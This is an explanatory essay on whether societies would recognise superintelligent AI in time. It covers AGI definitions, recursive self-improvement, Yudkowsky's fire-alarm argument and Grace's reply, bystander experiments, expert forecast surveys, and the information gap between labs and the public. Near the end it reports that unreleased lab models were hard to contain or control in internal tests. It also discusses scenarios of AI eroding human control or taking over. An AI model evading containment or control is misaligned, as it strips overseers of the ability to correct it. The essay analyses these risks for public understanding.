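# Would societies recognise superintelligent AI in time, and could they manage a disaster presented as progress?

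## What would it mean to recognise superintelligence in time?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system, though some companies now name it as their goal. If one emerged, people and institutions would have to realise what had happened, agree on it and respond while a response could still help. This would be harder if the system brought harm along with real benefits, and much of the public took the whole thing for progress.

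### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

An earlier milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. Researchers still define AGI differently, so two people can look at the same test results and honestly disagree about whether it exists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it as one that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025)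 compares AI with a well-educated adult, using human psychological tests adapted to ten areas of cognition. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, though newer models have since replaced both. Expert surveys often use another standard, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists alongside the others: a system that matches or beats an ordinary worker in most occupations.

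Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so on virtually any task in perhaps a tenth of the time. Being superhuman in one field, as AlphaFold is at predicting protein structures, does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum with no natural line at which superintelligence begins, so there may be no particular day on which it arrives. There may also be no particular machine to identify, because they allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

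Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program that rewrites its own code, so long as the gains of one cycle increase the capacity for the next. More AI involvement in research does not by itself show that such a loop exists. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a working group in October 2026 that had trouble drawing this boundary. Recursive self-improvement seems to be happening already if the term covers any process that AI greatly speeds up while humans still do some steps, but not if it requires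 AI to do everything. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers split over the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible at all.

As of December 2026, AI systems do much of the work that until recently took specialists. In runs listed by Genewein and colleagues, AI systems proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time; moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks; and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company put into use as of May 2026. The same article places the remaining human advantage in judgement,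 above all in choosing which problems to work on. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help, though the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it.

### Noticing, agreeing and acting

"Recognising" superintelligence can mean that someone notices, that enough people agree, or that someone acts. People often confuse these meanings, usually by describing a failure to act as a failure to notice.

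Hurricane Katrina is a well-documented case in which noticing the danger went better than acting on it. In *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, Irons (2006) applies an idea from the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who call a disaster a predictable surprise if leaders had all the information they needed and still failed to prevent it. Experts had known for years that the levees of New Orleans were vulnerable. In 2001 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely catastrophes facing the country. When the storm struck in August 2005, FEMA's only agent in the city told headquarters that he thought the worst case had come, and his superiors appear to have discounted or ignored much of what he reported. Louisiana's governor later said nobody had predicted that the levees would fail as they did.

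The line between noticing and acting is not always sharp, even within one person. In *missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette about a court case in which he was an expert witness and someone pressed him to change his testimony. He took six weeks to see that this was possible witness tampering and required action. Looking back, he asked "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" and thought that the answer often lies somewhere in between.

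People who follow AI have similarly noticed a change without agreeing on what it is. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that specialists in Australia disputed OpenAI's announcement.

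Agreement need not produce action either. Conitzer has met AI researchers who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet seem to live as before. His working group, convened by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, had to list concrete conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Nearly everyone in the room was worried, but their conditions ranged from better computer security to assurances that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members had quite different futures in mind. In the most extreme of these, AI thinks in concepts that humans cannot follow, and people watch the world change without understanding what is going on. Anyone who expects that future has to notice what is happening and reach agreement before it arrives.

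### The timing condition

Societies must notice, agree and act within the response window, which is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which action no longer prevents the harm.

Fire engineers make the same comparison when they design buildings. They compare the time available for a safe escape with the time people need, which includes much more than the walk to the exit. As Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How NFPA 101 defines building egress* explains, getting people to move at all takes detection, signalling and instructions. Kuligowski, Gwynne and colleagues identify human behaviour as the weak spot in these calculations, because engineers don't fully understand how people in a fire decide what to do. For AI, both the time available and the time needed are uncertain.

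Take an invented example. A usable sign of danger appears, and the window is four years. It takes one year before anyone competent notices the sign, two more before enough people agree that it is real, and three to pass a law, staff an agency and make companies comply. The response is complete after six years, two years too late. Here is what different improvements would do, in years:

| What changes | Notice | Agree | Act | Total | In time? |
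|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Perfect monitoring | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Instant agreement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | No, the window has just closed |
| Law and agency ready beforehand | 1 | 2 | ½ | 3½ | Yes |
| Partial preparation and a test agreed beforehand | 1 | ½ | 2 | 3½ | Yes |

This society has to save more than two years, and acting is the only step that takes longer than that. Money spent on even the best monitoring would therefore be wasted if nothing else changed. An instrument that produced a usable sign a year sooner would extend the window to five years, but the response would still be a year late. With other numbers, the answer changes. A government that could shut down a project overnight but needed a decade to believe that it should would do better to work on agreement. Past societies' long delays in admitting the harm of celebrated technologies suggest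 that this case is plausible.

The last row of the table reflects a proposal by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They argue that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening, so governments and companies should settle in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Their example is the moment when AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Settling this early lets people argue while delay does little harm, and it avoids relying on a dramatic event to alert them. Some disagreement will remain over whether the trigger point has been reached. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code while people still choose the research directions, and reasonable people could dispute whether that is more or less than half of the labour.

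### Why the window may be short

The philosopher MacAskill and his co-author Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, people walk on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

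They think that AI could bring about a decade like this, and their argument is mostly arithmetic. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by about 4 percent. Once the two are equal, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. By their estimate, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold, or perhaps 10,000-fold if laboratory experiments and equipment slow progress. Even their conservative scenario, in which the largest training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yields a ten-million-fold rise.

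The margin is large, but it depends on AI matching human researchers and on more AI thinking being a substitute for more researchers. Genewein and colleagues observe that explosive growth in finite systems normally slows into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen in automated AI research. Anthropic also objects that, even with more intelligence, people would have to wait to see a drug's effects over decades of use and to hold elections when the constitution allows, so most people would experience much slower change than the laboratories do.

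That is a good reason to doubt that daily life will transform within months. It is less reassuring about whether societies would have time to respond, because they also respond through elections, hearings and treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, it is as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They cite a US vaccine meeting in 2020 that was held almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. In their compressed decade, about ten months of technological change would happen during a month of waiting.

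For some problems, the time to act may also end before the danger arrives, while superintelligence is still a forecast. Early rules on autonomous weapons or the use of space may set precedents that last for decades. New institutions take years to negotiate, and whoever holds office when superintelligence appears will usually have won it years before. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, and sign an agreement on that basis. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign.

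### When a disaster looks like progress

All this assumes that people who see the change will also see it as a danger, but they may not. A disaster presented as progress is a large, hard-to-reverse harm that influential people or the general public describe as a success while it is happening. They may sincerely believe this. Three situations fit this definition, and each calls for a different response.

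In one kind of disaster presented as progress, the benefits are real but the harm is hidden. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a future in which people voluntarily hand one task after another to AI systems that do it better. Each handover improves something, but together they erode human control. People take longer to notice this because they judge each handover separately and find it good.

In another case, some people gain at the expense of others. If machines replace most labour, income shifts to those who own capital and land, and everyone else finds it harder to regain influence through work. Total output could boom throughout. The losers would know what had happened to them, but wider agreement would take a long time, because the winners would have the motive and the means to dispute the complaint, and could truthfully point to the growth figures.

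The remaining case is a harm that somebody deliberately describes as a benefit. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, companies would have a commercial reason to train AI systems to say that they enjoy servitude or feel nothing, even if the systems had feelings that matter morally. A ruler who built a robot police force with total personal loyalty would presumably present it as a public safety programme. Better statistics are of limited use in exposing such deception, which requires insiders, documents and investigators. The cases can also overlap, as when a company finds a hidden harm in its own product and goes on advertising the benefits.

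However, a glowing description is not evidence of a disaster. Most of what people call progress in medicine or farming did improve lives, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring enormous gains if societies handle it well. A society can therefore err either by failing to act on a real danger (a false negative) or by acting against one that does not exist (a false positive). Sceptics have some historical support, because AI researchers promised too much in earlier decades. Conitzer recalls that the resulting loss of reputation made academics wary of any talk about the future.

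MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation does little harm if it proves unnecessary, while certainty would come too late to be useful. They compare this to home insurance, which nobody can buy once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. The argument applies well to drafting laws or training officials, but less well to halting AI development. A false alarm there could delay medical treatments for years, and Anthropic warns that a partial slowdown might simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Suppose a measure would reliably prevent a harm of 100 units. If the measure itself does 1 unit of harm, it is worth taking once the probability of the larger harm exceeds 1 percent; if it does 50 units, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to act yet, because they have different actions in mind.

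## Would any single event show everyone that superintelligence had arrived?

If a society could count on some event to convince everybody at once, it could wait for that event and then act, without settling on a trigger point in advance. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, argued that no such event, which he called a fire alarm, will come before somebody has built AGI. Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, replied that people seldom have a fire alarm for any danger and often manage without one. AI has passed several famous milestones since they wrote, so some of what they expected can now be checked.

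### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm gets people to leave a building mainly by creating common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. After it rings, nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He thinks alarms do less to inform people about fires, since they mostly go off for nothing, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of one and finding a real fire. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence, yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. In the debate about AI, a fire alarm therefore means an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on the danger is now socially acceptable.

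Yudkowsky doubts that any single event will show everyone that superintelligence has arrived, and he draws on past breakthroughs to explain why. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that when experts cannot yet see how to do something, it seems about as difficult to them two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before. He accepts that some forecasts of fifty years were right.

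One of his readers illustrated this kind of uncertainty with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, both at the start and just before the final roll. Both estimates are correct, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Even perfect forecasters will get no warning of AGI if it depends on insights that arrive in this way, but they should see the remaining time shrink if it depends on work that accumulates, like digging a tunnel of known length.

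Most people also know less than Wright or Fermi did. Yudkowsky thinks the date of an invention depends on peak knowledge, meaning what the best-informed people in the leading project know, while everyone else judges by average knowledge. By late 1942 Fermi knew that his reactor would work, but a physicist outside the project could still have thought that nuclear energy was decades off. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go to find a time when everything the field could do with neural networks had since become a week's work for one graduate student. The most common answer was five years. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so he thinks that feeling is a poor guide to how much time is left.

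Yudkowsky suspected that many experts had no real forecast in mind. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers: putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky thought that anyone able to rule out AGI for decades should have had a list ready.

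Finally, Yudkowsky argues that every sign of AGI stays open to dispute. After each breakthrough, people still don't know how many more AGI requires, and critics can say that the latest feat was easier than it looked. By his reading of what leading researchers had said, they would accept that AGI was near only once they could see how to build it, stopped finding their own work difficult, or met a machine that impressed them in conversation. By then there would be little time left. He urged people to act on the warning signs they could already see. He also suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to act imagine that the odds are the same but everyone on Earth agrees about them and about the right response. If the hesitation disappears, it came from worry about other people's opinions.

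### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky based his account of alarms on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They invited male Columbia University students to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. While the students wrote, the researchers blew artificial white smoke through a wall vent and watched through one-way glass. They ended the trial if nobody reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it, by which time it was thick enough to make people cough.

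Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75 percent) reported the smoke. Another ten each sat with two actors, who had instructions to glance at the smoke, shrug and go on writing, and only one of the ten reported it. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had behaved like a student alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups, since 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38 percent), and only one of the 24 students in these groups did so within the first four minutes.

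The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately worries but tries to look calm, and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. But Grace recounts that the students who stayed put said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed they had paid little attention to the others in the room. Latané and Darley therefore believed that being in company had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. This would make the problem harder to fix than embarrassment, because people who have talked themselves out of a fear won't report it even in a private poll.

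Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Bystander Apathy* lists another cause, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will go first and bear the burden. Darley and Latané found evidence for it in an experiment where participants heard what sounded like a person having a seizure in another room. Those who believed that nobody else could hear responded more than three times as fast as those who believed that four others could. Nobody could see anyone else's reaction, so fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation. An alarm might not help here either, because people who all know about a danger can still leave it to each other.

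Later research supports the general effect. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) calls it one of the most robust findings in social psychology, though it disputes the story that inspired the research, that 38 neighbours watched a murder in New York in 1964 and did nothing. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled data from more than 7,000 participants in 2011 and found the effect weaker in plainly dangerous emergencies. The smoke experiment itself has less support. A British team reran it for a film, and the psychologist involved told Grace that people were always slower when they had company, but the team never wrote up the results.

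Bystanders can behave quite differently in real emergencies. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a teaching text, describes the first large test of the bystander effect outside the laboratory, which used recordings of street disputes in three countries. Somebody intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. One plausible reason for the contrast is that people can recognise a fight without having to interpret it, as they would white vapour coming from a vent. AI is more like the vapour because its signs also need interpreting. But the students who saw the vapour had only six minutes, among strangers, in a room where nobody had raised the subject. People have argued about AI in public for years, which gives them many more chances to correct a false impression that everyone else is calm.

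### What the experts' forecasts rested on

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance only after 122 years. (Yudkowsky gives the figures as 44 and 121.) Since occupations are made up of tasks, the answers should have been close. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers were guessing at something they could not estimate, and were guided by what sounded respectable.

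Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions. Before the researchers gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just put hard jobs further and further into the future will naturally put "all occupations" later still. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found the gap again, with dates of 2047 and 2116. They say they do not know the reason, but suggest question order and the possibility that some respondents were thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question ruled this out.

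This objection weakens Yudkowsky's claim about respectability more than his claim about guesswork, because another change of wording also had a large effect. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents were given a probability and asked by what year machines would have that chance of doing every task. The other half were given a year and asked for the probability. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group reached even odds after 17 years and the second after 34. Researchers may also not have known how much they disagreed. Individual forecasts varied widely, yet only 10 percent of those asked thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about the timing.

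Forecasts over a year or so have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a group made up largely of junior AI professionals made mostly accurate predictions of that year's scores on tests related to AI research. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that specialists and people with outstanding forecasting records had both underestimated progress on three older tests. Yudkowsky had allowed for useful predictions one or two years ahead. The successful forecasts show that AI progress is not wholly a matter of chance, at least where somebody can measure it. They do not establish which score, if any, will mean that AGI has arrived.

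### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that people show less caution when others are watching, but denies that they stay frozen until an alarm frees them to act. Her first examples are fires. In the filmed version of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm was also sounding, yet the person surrounded by actors still stayed, while the person alone jumped up to investigate. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions. Many grew visibly nervous, but they left quickly only once someone in a vest told them to. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. Witnesses and a fire expert later recalled customers who wanted to finish their meals.

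These are anecdotes, as Grace acknowledges in the case of the film, but they are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument because common knowledge is easily lost. If I know that people sometimes ignore alarms, I cannot be sure that the person beside me regards leaving as normal, and they cannot be sure that I do, so the alarm has not made this common knowledge.

Grace thinks that alarms get people out in more ordinary ways. They wake sleepers and alert people in other parts of the building. They give a cautious person something to point to besides a hunch. In dormitories and schools they also carry authority, since anyone who stays inside will have to argue with the staff. Someone wrote the evacuation policy long before there was any smoke, when it wasn't embarrassing to be cautious. Grace concludes that people should write cautious rules well before an emergency and give somebody the power to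 enforce them when it comes.

Without an authority, concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step people show slightly more or less worry, depending on how the others react. The first person to leave makes it easier for the next. Once the worried people form a recognisable group, they can get approval from one another and care less about what everybody else thinks. Grace sees a drawback in this, because such groups can become political camps, and the last holdouts may then be very hard to persuade. She names the ozone hole and recombinant DNA among the dangers that people took seriously without, as far as she knows, any single alarm.

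She is also unsure whether it is groups that get it wrong, since people may be too jumpy alone and calmer in company. Many of the situations she listed as producing the same discomfort as leaving a smoky room had nothing to do with danger, such as wearing a cape in public, being the first to dance, or correcting a professor's equation. She calls people affected by this general reluctance to stand out "groupstruck". If she is right, the pressure need not favour complacency. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated, but works among people who fear them, has the same reason to keep quiet.

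Grace's most useful point may be that people have to build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke would set them off, and others taught people what the sound means and made them practise leaving. AI has no equivalent because nobody has built one. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Grace would choose measurable benchmarks in advance to trigger a response that the authorities have already agreed on. Half-jokingly, she proposes that sirens sound in every building when GPT-7 appears, until the responsible authorities have checked it. She also argues that a statement by Stephen Hawking that AI is a problem is more like an alarm than any technical feat is, because a respected person has taken responsibility for the judgement.

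One reader replied that Grace had shown that alarms are rare, but not that societies do well without them. Yudkowsky would readily accept that alarms are rare. Common knowledge takes a lot of effort to create, so it will be missing wherever nobody has made that effort, and this reader thought the response to COVID-19 showed the resulting harm. Another reader pointed out that everyone has some experience of fire. A fire alarm reminds people of things they have seen and learned to do, whereas nobody has lived through the arrival of a superintelligence.

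Grace concedes much of this. She writes that the usual build-up of concern does not look "obviously up to the challenge", and adds in a footnote that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late. The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. If it takes fifteen years to persuade most people, that is soon enough for a danger thirty years away, but too late if there are only four years to respond.

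### The AI effect

A technical milestone would also be hard to use as an alarm, because people tend to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. This is known as the AI effect. Enthusiasts often complain that it moves the goalposts, but Yudkowsky thinks some of the moving is justified.

Yudkowsky's reason is a selection effect. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so machines will tend to master first the impressive-sounding tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, observers learned something about computers but, in his view, more about chess, which turned out to be playable at that level with methods of little use for anything else.

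The AI effect is a reasonable response to one surprise but much less so to a long run of them. Suppose that experts rate ten tasks as equally hard, at 50 on some scale of ability, when their true difficulties are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. A machine with an ability of 15 can already do two of them. Anyone who concludes that it has reached 50 is badly wrong, and critics are right to move the goalposts. But a machine that has done nine of the ten must have an ability of at least 85, so critics can no longer dismiss its record by saying of each task that it proved easier than expected.

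How the machine achieved its result also matters. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously than Deep Blue because its designers had applied fairly general learning techniques to a particular game. He saw this as evidence that existing methods would go further than he had thought, but accepted that nobody could say whether AGI was now ten years away.

### Go, ChatGPT and the Riemann hypothesis

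AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Some people had previously named Go as a thing they would expect to see shortly before AGI. The researchers in the first survey answered between early May and late June of that year, with the match fresh in their minds, and still put even odds on machines doing every task 45 years away. Later surveys asked nearly the same questions:

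| Year of survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

For six years, the date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task hardly moved. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and by that autumn the expected date was 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. They cannot separate ChatGPT's influence from that of the year's other events, including two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. Even so, expert opinion can shift a long way in a short time. This fits Grace's picture of gradual escalation better than Yudkowsky's expectation that people would remain about as uncertain as they were until close to the end.

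ChatGPT was a poor alarm. In 2017 Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics in the final years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. He had also listed impressive conversation among the signs that would persuade researchers. After ChatGPT appeared, one reader returned to his essay and asked whether it was already an AGI, since it seemed pretty smart in conversation, or whether that impression was wrong. In 2025 AI was less prominent in public opinion than the typical forecaster had expected, according to the review of that year's forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, although the typical forecaster had been about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth.

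People who follow AI closely have kept raising their expectations without any single decisive event. In the spring of 2026, a standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than the panel had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a harder test, because so many people had agreed beforehand that it would be momentous. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In 2023 the surveyed researchers had expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, but it took three. Levent Alpöge found the proof with his company's AI, Claude, as Understanding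 AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

Mathematicians agreed almost at once on one point, that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Mathematicians could agree so quickly because they had built the checking software years earlier and had come to trust it. The episode supports Grace's view that people construct the conditions for common knowledge.

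However, they all now knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that an AI had helped to prove it. People could still dispute whether AGI had arrived, using familiar arguments. Levent Alpöge had guided the approach, although he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two months earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but held that solving them is only a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

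This is a serious position, though it could look like the AI effect, because mathematicians valued understanding before any machine could produce proofs. The selection argument can also be made more broadly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. A formal proof is about as checkable as an answer can be. If most of the famous successes belong to this one class, they are more like a single large surprise than nine out of ten. Finding out requires looking at open-ended work, where people also disagree about what would count as success.

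### Why experts disagree on whether AGI is here

By the autumn of 2026, some prominent people in the industry had declared that AGI existed, while others who were just as well informed were still forecasting it. On November 25, five days after the Riemann proof, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He defines this as an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. So in his view, a machine could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to do some of that thinking.

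Demis Hassabis has a more demanding idea of AGI, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those shown by the most creative people. According to The Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he expects it within two to three years and has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The training material would not contain the answer, so the AI could succeed only through something like discovery.

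By Legg's standard the 1911 test is far too hard, because almost every human would fail it. One founder could therefore consider a system AGI when the other did not. People could also dispute the test's result. A system might fail because it had too little training text, since what survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers normally use. If it passed, critics would ask whether the training text had included some later physics.

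People can also reasonably disagree about whether to judge a model alone or together with the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar puzzles was either mediocre or nearly perfect depending on that software. Another dispute is over how to treat uneven abilities. If AGI is defined by an average across many abilities, brilliance in mathematics can make up for weakness elsewhere, but not if the definition requires competence at everything.

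Yudkowsky was right, then, that people would still be able to dispute the signs. He predicted the social climate less well. He expected the heads of prestigious research groups to keep ridiculing people who worried until the last piece was in place, and he doubted that anyone would ever be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. Legg and Hassabis now call it imminent in public. The embarrassment eased without a fire alarm, much as Grace would have predicted, but it was only one of the obstacles to agreement.

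Superintelligence itself might also become impossible to deny. Yudkowsky took seriously a future in which outsiders see little until the equivalent of Hiroshima. Grace considers Hiroshima a candidate for a real fire alarm, since on August 6, 1945 the whole world had reason to take nuclear weapons seriously at the same moment. She is careful about the comparison because it is unclear what the equivalent of leaving the building would have been. For Japan, the closest equivalent seems to be surrender, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

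## Who could see it coming, and would their measurements show it?

If no single event will settle for everyone whether AI has become superintelligent, people have to judge from evidence such as test scores, company records and the accounts of laboratory staff. Most of this evidence comes from a handful of companies, and outsiders receive it later, often without the most useful parts. The measurements also have weaknesses, some of which get worse as AI approaches or passes human ability.

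### What the laboratories know first

A company can use an AI model for months before anyone outside knows it exists. In November 2026 the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. None of these models yet far surpasses people in virtually every field. But they have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and some insiders want to stop training new models.

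Neither company disputed the gap in its response. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily weigh what they say, but some of the gap is on the public record. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and described this as routine, since it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks,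 but the improvement was smaller than the one earlier in the year, so the existence of a secret model is weak evidence of a dramatic leap. The Riemann proof is stronger evidence, because it too came from an unreleased version of Claude, and the public learned what the model could do before anyone outside Anthropic could try it.

Companies also have far more computing power to run their models on than their customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, offhandedly puts the difference at roughly 10,000-fold, so a company can get much more out of the same model than its customers can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives a more careful figure. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Before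 June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Someone testing one copy of the released model could not have seen that change.

### How long everyone else waits

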